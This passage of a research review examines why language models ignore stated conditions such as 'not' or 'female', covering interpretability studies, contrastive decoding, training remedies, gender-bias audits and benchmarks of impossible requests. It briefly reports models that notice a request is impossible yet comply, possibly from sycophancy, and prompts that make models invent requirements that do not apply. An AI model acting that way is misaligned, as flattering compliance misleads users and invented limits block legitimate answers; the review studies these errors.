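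The published cases show that the right answer could be recovered from the model, but they include no success rate over a full test set. The method builds a new circuit for each prompt and selects it for favouring a particular answer. If the automatic guess about that answer is wrong, the search could strengthen a false answer. A useful test would apply the method to many prompts, including ones that the full model already gets right.

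### Stated gender

The closest comparable work on gender concerns translation. English nouns such as "housekeeper" don't show a person's gender, but their translations into Italian, Spanish or French usually do, so a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence can determine the right form. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,582 pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". Translation models got both sentences right in 33% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model and language. The general-purpose models they were built from did so in 10% to 24% of pairs.

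The group ranked attention heads by how much weight they gave the pronoun while the model translated the noun and its article. The group then switched off the highest-ranked heads, using only cases the model had solved correctly beforehand. The table shows how often the preferred article changed gender across the three languages.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
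|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 to 6 of 1,024 | 74% to 79% | 4% to 10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 to 17 of 672 | 50% to 52% | 5% to 8% |
| TowerPlus | 7 to 16 of 672 | 19% to 28% | About 1% |

Switching off up to 20 random heads made little difference. Without the selected heads, the models often behaved as though "she" were missing and defaulted to the masculine form. "He" depended less on these heads because it matched the default, though it may also act through other parts of the model.

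A model can have a strong masculine default and still use the pronoun. When the sentence had a neutral pronoun, TowerPlus chose the masculine form about 90% of the time, more than the other translation models, yet it also solved the most pairs. Attention to the pronoun isn't enough to weaken the default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that attention to pronouns rose most at one stage of training, while the masculine default clearly weakened at a later stage.

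Manna and colleagues tested only cases that the models had solved, so their results show how a model uses a stated gender but not why it sometimes fails to. They also did not test a way to fix these failures. Other studies of gender inside models address different problems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examines search systems whose relevance scores change with gendered words, which is almost the opposite of ignoring them. It traces the changes to a few late heads that also help match a query's words to a document, so switching those heads off could make the search worse. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares head activations for different pairings of pronouns and occupations and finds the largest differences in two layers, but this evidence is only correlational.

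A search found no similar work on requests such as "outstanding female AI scientists", so it is unknown whether a model that names Yann LeCun fails to process the word "female" or processes it but still produces a familiar name. Researchers could start with cases where the model names a man even though it can identify suitable women, and patch in activations from a request it answers correctly, such as one for female novelists. If strengthening the signal for "female" at the end of the prompt changed the answer to a woman's name, the signal had probably been too weak. If the signal was already as strong as in the successful request, competition from the familiar name would be the more likely cause.

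## Remedies that have been tested

Researchers have tried to correct these errors by changing how the model picks each word, how users phrase requests and how developers train the model. (The attention sinking and circuit repair described in the last section were mainly experiments on causes.) Training has produced the largest gains so far, but only for negation. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for any remedy on requests such as "outstanding female AI scientists".

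### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding chooses each output word by comparing its probability under two prompts or two models. Zhang and colleagues compare the user's prompt with a copy that lacks one token. They introduced the method in 2024 as self-contrastive decoding and revised it in 2025 under the name CoDA. Neither version requires any training:

1. Delete one token of the prompt at a time (or mask it, in CoDA) and compute the next-token probabilities again.
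2. Find a token whose removal barely changes the prediction. This is the suspected ignored condition.
3. Score each possible next token by the formula below and pick the highest.

score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | shortened prompt)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each name is one token. A model gives Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.30 with the word "female" in the prompt and 0.40 without it, while Fei-Fei Li gets 0.20 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks Bengio. Contrastive decoding scores each name by the natural log of the ratio of its two probabilities. The ratio is 0.75 for Bengio and 4 for Li, so their scores are −0.29 and 1.39, and contrastive decoding picks Li.

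This works only because "female" had some effect. If it had none, every ratio would be 1 and the scores would not favor any name. That is a problem for a method aimed at overshadowing, which by definition means that the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same. Negation usually has an effect to amplify, since Zhou and colleagues found that "not" nearly always shifts the preference in the right direction. It is not known whether "female" does the same.

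The second step also can't distinguish an ignored condition from a harmless word. Deleting "some" from "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists" should barely change the prediction, just as deleting an ignored condition would. If the method selects "some", all the ratios are close to 1 and tiny differences determine the answer. The published formulas don't resolve this. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues first treat negative values as evidence of overshadowing, then describe a negative total as evidence that there is none.

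Ratios can also favour unlikely words. CoDA drops any candidate with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, but that is a low bar. An invented name with a probability of 0.05 with "female" and 0.005 without it would pass, and its ratio of 10 would beat Li's. A more cautious formula is common in work on models that process images, as *CONCOR* (2026) describes:

score(y) = (1 + w) × logit under the full prompt − w × logit under the altered prompt

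The weight w controls how much the comparison affects the ranking. With w = 1, the formula ranks candidates by the first probability squared, divided by the second. This gives 0.8 for Li, 0.5 for the invented name and 0.225 for Bengio, so Li ranks first. As w becomes very large, the formula approaches CoDA's plain subtraction, where the original ranking no longer counts.

#### Words that appear only under the full prompt

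Some candidates pass the cut-off only when the condition is present. For example, Daphne Koller, another AI scientist, might have a probability of 0.10 with "female" and almost none without it. Her ratio would be enormous, so CoDA instead divides by the smallest shortened-prompt probability among the candidates that "female" made less likely. If Bengio is the only such candidate, her ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and she ranks below him. If there is also a man whose probability fell from 0.02 to 0.01, her ratio is 0.10/0.02 = 5, and she ranks above Li. Her score can therefore depend heavily on an unrelated name, even though a candidate like her is the strongest evidence that the model used the condition.

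The 2024 rule is different. In effect, such a candidate wins only if the condition made all the other candidates less likely.

### How well contrastive decoding works

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on random tokens, the time task and a set of questions called Celebrity, which the paper does not describe. The method reduced the hallucination rate by between 11.2% and 39.4% in relative terms. The largest reduction was for Phi-2 on the time task, from 23.1% to 14.0%, and the smallest was for Llama-2-13B on Celebrity, from 86.1% to 76.4%.

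The 2025 tests also included two public datasets. MemoTrap includes proverbs that the model must end with an unusual word, and NQ-Swap has documents in which a random name replaces the usual answer to a question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Test | Greedy decoding | Step-by-step reasoning | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 30.1 | 41.9 |
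| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
| Overshadow, time task | 41.4 | 40.4 | 65.0 |
| Overshadow, random tokens | 20.8 | Not tested | 46.8 |

CoDA also beat the other methods on every test with Mistral-7B. The gains are large, but Llama still got almost three quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong.

The method did little harm to the model's other abilities. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 75.6 to 73.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 42.7 to 41.2 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Its scores on three other benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points, so its average did not change. But the method needs more computing power, because the model has to process a new version of the prompt for every token it tests.

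#### The missing tests

Zhang and colleagues built gender and negation tasks, but neither paper reports how well contrastive decoding works on them. The evidence for the method therefore doesn't cover these two kinds of error, which open the first paper's list of examples and its discussion of ignored negation. The MemoTrap proverbs are the closest substitute because the model also follows a familiar pattern there instead of a stated condition.

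One appendix compares ways to choose which tokens to mask, including four tools that find named entities. The four tools did about as well as testing every token in turn, but they detect the names of people, places and organisations, so they would normally skip both "female" and "not".

The 2024 test of whether the method can predict errors before they happen included gender. For Llama-2-7B, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught, was between 49% and 66%. Llama's average error rate on this task was 62.4%, so if the test used only the rare queries, a program that always predicted an error would score higher, at about 77%.

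It is also unclear whether CoDA's gains come from comparing prompts or simply from disturbing the usual ranking. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes a suitable control, for models that process images, in which random numbers replace the contrastive adjustment. Nobody seems to have tried this control with CoDA.

### Reminders and step-by-step prompts

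The cheapest remedy is to state the condition again. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found no consistent benefit. Repeating the less common condition raised the error rate in 10 of 19 comparisons and lowered it in nine, with an average change of about −0.2 percentage points. (The paper prints one of the increases, from 50.4% to 55.6%, as a decrease.)

They tried two other prompts on the Celebrity questions only:

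| Model | No change | Condition repeated | Instruction to follow all conditions | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.7% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 87.1% |

None of the prompts changed these error rates by much. The models date from 2023 and were much worse at following instructions than current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a reminder would do today.

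Step-by-step reasoning seems to help when the right answer is in the prompt. In the 2025 tests, it more than doubled Llama's score on NQ-Swap, where the model can reread the document, but slightly lowered its score on the time task, where the answer is an arbitrary year that the model has to recall. Sampling several answers and picking the most consistent one lowered the score in nine of 14 comparisons. This is unsurprising, since if a model usually ignores a condition, most of the sampled answers will ignore it too.

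Remedies for negation errors have also had mixed results. *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) reported that dozens of models were not robust to negation when they reasoned step by step. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) tested prompts that warn the model about negation or assign it a persona. These prompts raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percentage points, and by much more on one category of negated questions, but reordering the prompts without changing their meaning made the results unstable.

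Guidance specific to a type of negated question may work better than a general request for step-by-step reasoning. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) gives models an abstract outline of the question type and a strategy for answering it. On questions about images, this improved all six models tested by 2.45 to 17.17 points and did better than adding four worked examples. The general request helped five of the models but reduced the accuracy of the sixth, InternVL3-8B, from 63.8% to 58.3%.

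There is little evidence on whether prompts reduce these errors in the reasoning models of 2026. Switching on reasoning made Grok 4.1 much more consistent about "should" and "should not", as described earlier, but that compares two modes of one model, not two prompts. Researchers have yet to test whether a reminder helps a model that already reasons before it answers. In the lists of women physicists, the main problem seemed to be a shortage of real names, and repeating "female" in the prompt would not supply more.

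### Training against the excluded answer

An early training remedy lowers the probability of the word that a negation rules out. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT. Software negated sentences from Wikipedia, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 negations correct. The model was then given the original sentence followed by the negated one, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". The method worked poorly without the original sentence as a reference, since the model would then learn to avoid words that might be right.

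The penalty for the ruled-out word, here "soul", is the unlikelihood loss:

loss = −log(1 − p("soul" | both sentences))

The first loss term is 2.30 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 90% and 0.11 if it gives 10%. A second term penalised any change in the model's predictions for sentences without the negation, to preserve what BERT had already learned.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the trained model on four sets of negated statements not used in training. The average rate at which BERT's top guess was the ruled-out word fell from 9.0% to 3.9%, and accuracy on the plain statements stayed the same. These rates are low partly because BERT often fails to complete even the plain statements correctly. On its best set, it completed only 29% of them correctly. For that set, dividing the rate of ruled-out guesses by the accuracy on plain statements, as in the relative hallucination rate,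 gives 0.74 before training and 0.41 after, so the problem was far from solved. On two of the other sets, the protective term alone produced more than half of the improvement.

The loss specifies which word to avoid but not which word to predict instead. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", BERT's first choice changed from "Paris" to "vain", which is good English but doesn't name a place.

The benefit also faded when Hosseini and colleagues trained the model further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a small training set, the unlikelihood version scored 9 points higher than ordinary BERT on pairs with negation. With two large sets, the advantage shrank to 1.8 and 0.3 points. They suspected that the later training had erased what the model learned about negation, but mixing in the unlikelihood examples did not help.

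The choice of negating words may also matter. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) used a corpus with more than 200 negating expressions for additional pretraining. Training on affixes such as "un-" improved the handling of negation much more than training on single words such as "not" and "never", which most earlier work had used.

### Larger shifts for more confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective around their finding that models often respond to "not" too weakly. Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT, exaggerates the model's own response until it is strong enough to change the answer, then trains the model to respond that way. The target for the first token of the answer is

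target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits)

where "plain" and "negated" refer to the original model's output for the two versions of a question. At β = 1, the target is what the model already does. The method uses the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led its closest rival on the plain question.

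Suppose the logits on the plain question are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris", a lead of 4. Adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still wins. This shifts the difference by 3, but the target is for "Paris" to lead by 4, which requires a shift of 8. The method therefore sets β to 8/3, or about 2.7. A less confident answer requires a smaller shift. If "Madrid" had led by only 2 on the plain question and "not" had the same effect, the required shift would be 4 and β about 1.3.

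This target is closely related to contrastive decoding. Rearranging the formula gives β × negated logits − (β − 1) × plain logits, which is the earlier weighted formula with w = β − 1 and "not" as the deleted word. In effect, ALiT trains the model to give the contrastive answer by itself, with a separate weight for each question. Contrastive decoding without training is therefore an obvious comparison, but Yoon and colleagues did not include it.

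One remedy tested was to train Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, with an added penalty for changing its answers to plain questions. On new PopQA questions, the answer change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows the results on the other five benchmarks, which the training did not include. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Training | Answer changed | Right kind, if changed | Changed and right kind | Answer diversity | General ability |
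|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 77.68 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 51.6% | 84.5% | 77.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 85.7% | 39.1% | 76.98 |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52.2% | 83.7% | 77.36 |

Unlikelihood training again made the model less likely to give the original answer but didn't teach it a suitable replacement. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, had the same weakness, because a model can satisfy the objective by making the original answer very unlikely, whatever it outputs instead.

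Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer of the same kind, taken at random from another question. It did slightly better than ALiT in the fourth column, but the model kept giving the same few answers. Answer diversity, the share of answers other than the most common one in each category, fell from 91% to 8% on PopQA. The random targets probably caused this, because a model that learns to spread its probability over many cities will still name whichever is slightly more probable every time. When the model's most common answer was the one to avoid, the answer change rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

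ALiT raised the rate to 40.2% in those cases and to 67.1% in all others. These figures are hard to reconcile with overall rates of 85% and 97%, since the two groups together cover all the questions. Different averaging methods may explain the gap. Either way, the model still did worst when the question ruled out the answer it favoured.

The remedy lowered scores on four benchmarks of general ability by an average of 0.36 points. Scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and rose by 0.2 points on a test of following instructions. Accuracy on plain questions did not fall.

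These are the best results for any remedy against ignored negation, but they come from one model, and all the test questions use the same four negating expressions as the training data. A model could do well by learning to avoid its first answer whenever it sees one of these expressions. That would cause mistakes when the negation applies to another part of the question, as in "What is the capital of the Iberian country that is not Portugal?", where "Madrid" is right. The plain questions and the general benchmarks would not reliably reveal this shortcut. The BERT model that learned to decline questions containing "n't" took a similar one.

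ALiT would also need changes to work for gender. Almost any other city is a right answer to the question about Spain, so the method only has to move the original answer out of first place. In a request for female AI scientists, it would stop as soon as any name ranked above Yann LeCun, and that name could be another man's, such as Yoshua Bengio. The target would have to require that a woman's name rank first, so the training data would have to identify suitable women for each request.

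## How these errors relate to other findings of bias

A man on a list of female scientists looks like gender bias, and bias may have helped put him there. But most research on gender bias in language models examines different situations. Gender can bear on an answer in three ways:

| Gender in the query | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and relevant | A request for female AI scientists | The model ignores the stated gender |
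| Missing | A story about a doctor and a nurse that doesn't say which of them is the man | The model fills the gap with a stereotype |
| Present but irrelevant | Two equally good résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's | The choice depends on the name |

The errors in the first and last rows are opposites. In the first, models fail to change a list of scientists when "female" is replaced with "male", while in the last, they change which candidate gets the job when the names on two résumés are swapped, which should make no difference.

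### When the query leaves a gap

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. Nothing in the text indicates which is which, so these odds come from what the models associate with men and women. Using statistics this way is reasonable as long as the model treats the results as odds, but it makes an error if it then calls the doctor "he" as if the text had said so.

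The models then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (share of doctors who operate / share of nurses who operate)

Both models nearly always estimated that no nurses operate, which makes the odds that the person who operated is the doctor infinite, whatever they were before. In all 210 sessions where Claude made this estimate first, it gave a 100% probability that the person who operated was the doctor, whether that person was the man or the woman. A stated fact can therefore completely override a stereotype, at least when the fact settles the question.

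The study's title refers to a second result, in which the models rated the fairness of an imaginary person's remark. The person had said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude always gave a 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender in the same way. But if no nurses operate, both the man and the woman are certainly doctors and the remark is wrong, so the low ratings fit the models' own estimates. The models' equally harsh ratings of similar remarks about butchers are better evidence of hypocrisy, because many people who aren't butchers carve meat.

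### When gender should make no difference

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. Each model was given a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. It then judged the same pair again with the names swapped, so an even-handed model would have chosen men and women equally often.

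The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. Because each pair appeared twice, the share of pairs in which the woman won both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the rate at which they chose the woman to 58.9%. When the models scored one résumé at a time, the difference was negligible, so the preference mostly matters when a model has to choose between nearly equal candidates. The order of the résumés mattered more than gender, with the first one winning 63.5% of the time.

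Stereotypes explain only part of the models' preference for women. The models favoured women more in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48), but they also favoured them in mostly male professions. Carpentry was the only profession where the difference was not statistically significant.

In some languages, users can hardly avoid revealing their gender, even when it is irrelevant. An Italian student, for example, has to write "studente" (male) or "studentessa" (female). In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial models in Italian to suggest five degree courses. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested computer engineering and economics to both the man and the woman. It added medicine, communication science and biotechnology for the man, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology for the woman.

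The group scored each list from 0 to 15 for how strongly it favoured science and technology. The scores for masculine and feminine wording differed by 1.20 points, measured as the average distance the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match. With men's and women's names in the prompts, the difference was 1.73 points. Across the group's measures, word endings alone produced 61% to 76% of the difference that names did. Most of this effect came from prompts that told the model "You are a student", where the gap was 2.62 points. For "I am a student", which is what a real student would write, the gap was 0.50. The effect is therefore more worrying for developers who assign a model a persona than for students who ask for themselves.

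The direction of the bias can also vary with the task. Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, had four models choose references for 660 real articles from lists in which each paper's invented authors were all men or all women. When each gender was equally rare in its list, GPT-4o selected papers under men's names about 9% more often than papers under women's names. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list, and no model had a significant preference when the list was evenly mixed. GPT-4o, which was also among Rozado's 22 models, therefore favoured women as job candidates and men as authors.

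### Too much weight on gender

*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger excess. The study gave GPT-4o descriptions of symptoms of ADHD, a disorder of attention and impulse control, and had it assign each description to "women", "men" or, as a check, "basketball". For the type of ADHD that combines inattention with hyperactivity, 93.1% of the gendered answers were "women". Women made up 61.3% of 1,357 patients with this type at Dutch clinics, which the study used as a clinical proxy. When the options were instead names such as Kristin and Shawn, the women's share of answers was 60.7%.

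Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that explicit gender words may trigger the model's training against bias and make it overcorrect. The order of the options is a simpler explanation. "Women" always came before "men", but the man's name always came before the woman's. GPT-4o tended to pick the first résumé in Rozado's test, and the same tendency here would favor "women" in the first case and the man's name in the second, which matches the direction of the observed difference.

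The comparison also depends on the choice of proxy. Most studies find that more men than women have an ADHD diagnosis, so even 60.7% would look too high against a more typical sample.

The "explicit cue" in this study is also only a pair of answer options. The descriptions don't give anyone's gender, so the model had no gender cue to overweight, as it can with a name on a résumé. It was guessing the missing gender, and its guesses went well beyond what the proxy supported.

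### Why one score can't capture neglect and excess

A condition can have too little effect on an answer or too much, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. The clearest demonstration comes from a question, unrelated to gender, that spread on social media in February 2026: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many models said "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" only because it always prefers the cautious option. Testing for this requires asking about a trip that doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash.

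They wrote 100 pairs of this kind, in which a small edit reverses the right answer, and tested ten models. Their main score, selectivity, is

selectivity = 1 − share missed − share misapplied

where the model misses a requirement that applies or acts on one that doesn't.

| | Missed | Misapplied | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% | 0.82 |
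| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would come first in a test that only included questions where the requirement applies, but it comes fourth on selectivity. Selectivity is fairer, but it still combines missing the requirement and misapplying it into one score. A model that misses the requirement 30% of the time and never misapplies it gets 0.70, and so does a model that never misses it and misapplies it 30% of the time.

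Scores for gender bias have the same problem. A model that ignored gender would do perfectly on the résumé test but would answer a request for female scientists with its usual list of men. A model that reacted strongly to every mention of gender could fail the résumé test but list women when asked. If a score subtracts a preference for men from a preference for women, GPT-4o's results on résumés and references would partly cancel out and make it look fairer than it is on either task. An audit needs at least to measure separately how often a model ignores gender when it matters and how often it reacts to gender when it doesn't.

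### Similar errors without a social group

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work as described. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation, but the right response is to point out the problem. The table shows the percentage of requests on which a model did point it out.

| Trap | Example | Average of 12 models | Best model |
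|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying water with a slotted spoon | 22% | 53% |
| Wrong environment | Lighting a lighter 50 metres under water | 23% | 46% |
| Impossible timing or biology | Buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain | 31% | 63% |
| Broken rule | Paying with a photograph of banknotes | 31% | 63% |

Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, at 8.8%. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them and kept those versions. Li and colleagues fixed their questions before testing any model, and their ten models chose the right action 80% to 100% of the time when a requirement applied. They did worse on the car-wash type of question, in which something has to be physically present, averaging 73%.

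Ignorance explains few of the SaliTrap failures. Four of the models had sometimes noticed a problem and carried out the request anyway. Asked about the same fact without the surrounding task, they got more than 90% of those cases right. In these cases the models did not overlook the problem either. GLM-5.1 noticed it and complied on 44% of all requests, compared with 27% on which it noticed and objected. (Wu and colleagues' figure of 86% compliance after noticing leaves out the objections. With them included, it is about 60%.)

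MemoTrap, a set of proverbs that a model has to end with an unusual word, is a cleaner example of a model ignoring a condition. The prompt contains the right answer, the instruction is clear and no social group is involved, so missing knowledge, vagueness and stereotypes can't explain the errors. The remaining explanation is that the instruction conflicts with a very common sequence of words.

### One cause or several?

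The case for a common cause is that all these errors can arise in the same way: a strong default favours one answer, and a condition pushes against it but not hard enough. Li and colleagues measured this directly in seven open models. They varied the distance to a car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is fine if it is close. They then compared the log-odds of "walk" over "drive". To a good approximation,

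preference for walking to the car wash = preference for walking to the coffee shop − a constant

The need for the car lowered each model's preference for walking by a constant amount at every distance, between 2.0 and 10.1 units depending on the model, but the answer still depended on distance. If a model's preference for walking to a nearby coffee shop is 8 and the constant is 5, its preference for walking to a car wash at the same distance is 3, so it still recommends walking. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly only because its preference for walking was weak, at 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, which is less than its constant of 2.5.

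The word "not" had much the same effect in Zhou and colleagues' models, shifting them in the right direction but often not far enough. The masculine default in translation and the errors on random tokens and proverbs also fit the view that a stereotype is just another frequent pattern, with no special role in the mechanism. The stereotype does, however, determine which people are left out.

The main argument against a common cause is that models sometimes seem to overcorrect. Defaults learned from frequent text can't easily explain why models prefer women for mostly male jobs, or why Claude Opus 4.6 applies requirements that aren't there but never misses one that is. Chat training is a plausible source of both, since it rewards caution and may reward avoiding stereotypes, but none of these studies tested that. The two requirement errors were also distributed differently in Li and colleagues'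 results, with misses concentrated in questions about physical presence and misapplied requirements about equally common in every type of question.

Other differences support the same conclusion. More capable models avoided more of the traps in SaliTrap, whereas Rozado found no link between the preference for women and either model size or reasoning. A model can also fail the car-wash question because it doesn't infer the unstated requirement that the car be there. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating this requirement, Llama 4 Scout improved by 16 percentage points and seven of the ten models improved by 7 points or less. A model that recognizes that a request is impossible but complies anyway may do so because of sycophancy.

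The errors of neglect therefore seem likely to share a mechanism, but it probably doesn't also cause the errors of excess. Running the tests for negation, gendered requests, proverbs and résumés on the same large set of models would be more informative than another benchmark. If all these errors had one cause, models that did badly on one test should also do badly on the others.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

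These errors are usually compared to the Moses illusion, the tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) summarises the standard explanation, which is that people only partially match a question to memory as they read, so they are more likely to miss a wrong word if it is close in meaning to the right one. For example, fewer people object when a question about the comic strip *Peanuts* calls Snoopy a cat than when it calls him a mouse.

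Language models have made mistakes of this kind too. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question about which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, so a model that answers only "Antoni Gaudí" has missed the error. A version of GPT-3 missed the error in such questions 72% of the time, while GPT-4 corrected the one about the Sagrada Familia.

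Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such errors don't prove a missing ability. They point to another human bias, the tendency to judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, which nobody takes to mean that people can't reason about probability.

The likeness doesn't show that the causes are the same. A partial match in human memory and a strong next-token probability could both produce "two". Researchers can compare people and models by checking whether the same changes make the error more or less common in both, for example replacing "Moses" with names that are more or less similar to "Noah". The likeness has failed this kind of check on other illusions. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three types of faulty sentence that people tend to accept, and none of the models was consistently fooled in the way people are.

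People also seem less prone to some of these errors. In Li and colleagues' test, nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, although the raters had an advantage because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. Vitali and Banaji found that people judged the remark about the doctor more harshly than similar remarks about butchers or construction workers, while the models' responses condemned all of them.

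### Hallucination or bias?

The same answer can be both a hallucination and a case of bias. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, not the group that studied overshadowing) tested this with short passages about several people, each followed by a question about who did what. Versions of a passage differed only in the people's social attributes, so that the correct answer fitted a stereotype, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. All seven models made the most errors when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype and the fewest when it fitted one. For gender, the difference between those two versions was statistically significant in six of the seven models.

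The experiment is good evidence that social associations can make a model disregard what a text states. It can't separate the effect of stereotypes from that of frequency, though, because passages that contradict a stereotype are probably also rarer in the training data. The changed surgeon riddle is better for separating them because stereotypes and frequency favor different answers there.

Whether an error is called a "hallucination" or a "bias" affects whose harm gets noticed. If a conference organiser asks for female speakers and gets a list that includes men, "hallucination" draws attention to the organiser, who received a wrong answer, while "bias" draws attention to the women who were left out without knowing it. With the résumés, no statement is false, since either candidate is a defensible choice. The harm to rejected applicants only becomes visible when someone swaps the names and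 compares many decisions. When a model ignores "not", usually no social group is harmed, but the user may act on the opposite of the correct answer.

Whether researchers call these errors hallucination or bias also determines what they measure. Suppose two models each answer 100 requests for women and 100 for men. The first names someone of the wrong gender in 20 of the requests for women and in none of those for men. The second makes this error in ten requests from each group. Both have a hallucination rate of 10%, but the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. The overall rate alone doesn't show the first model's bias, and the second model would get a perfect score on the gap despite its 20 errors.

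The remedies can work against each other. Employers can hide applicants' names from a model that screens résumés, but hiding gender would make it impossible to answer a request for female scientists. To answer that request, the model must give more weight to the word "female", and training it to do so could also strengthen its reaction to a woman's name on a résumé. When a request doesn't specify gender, the model should leave it open or ask. Telling a model to ignore gender is less effective than removing gender information. Jiangen He's instruction not to guess gender from names or prefer male authors reduced the bias only slightly, and it strengthened the preference for the majority when most authors were women.

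Li and colleagues' results show how easily a prompt meant to help a model notice hidden requirements can make it apply requirements that don't exist. They told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. It noticed about as many hidden requirements as before, but it applied nonexistent ones 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts, such as one telling the model to check first whether a task is feasible, made two models avoid many more traps. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that had started objecting to everything would also have appeared to improve.
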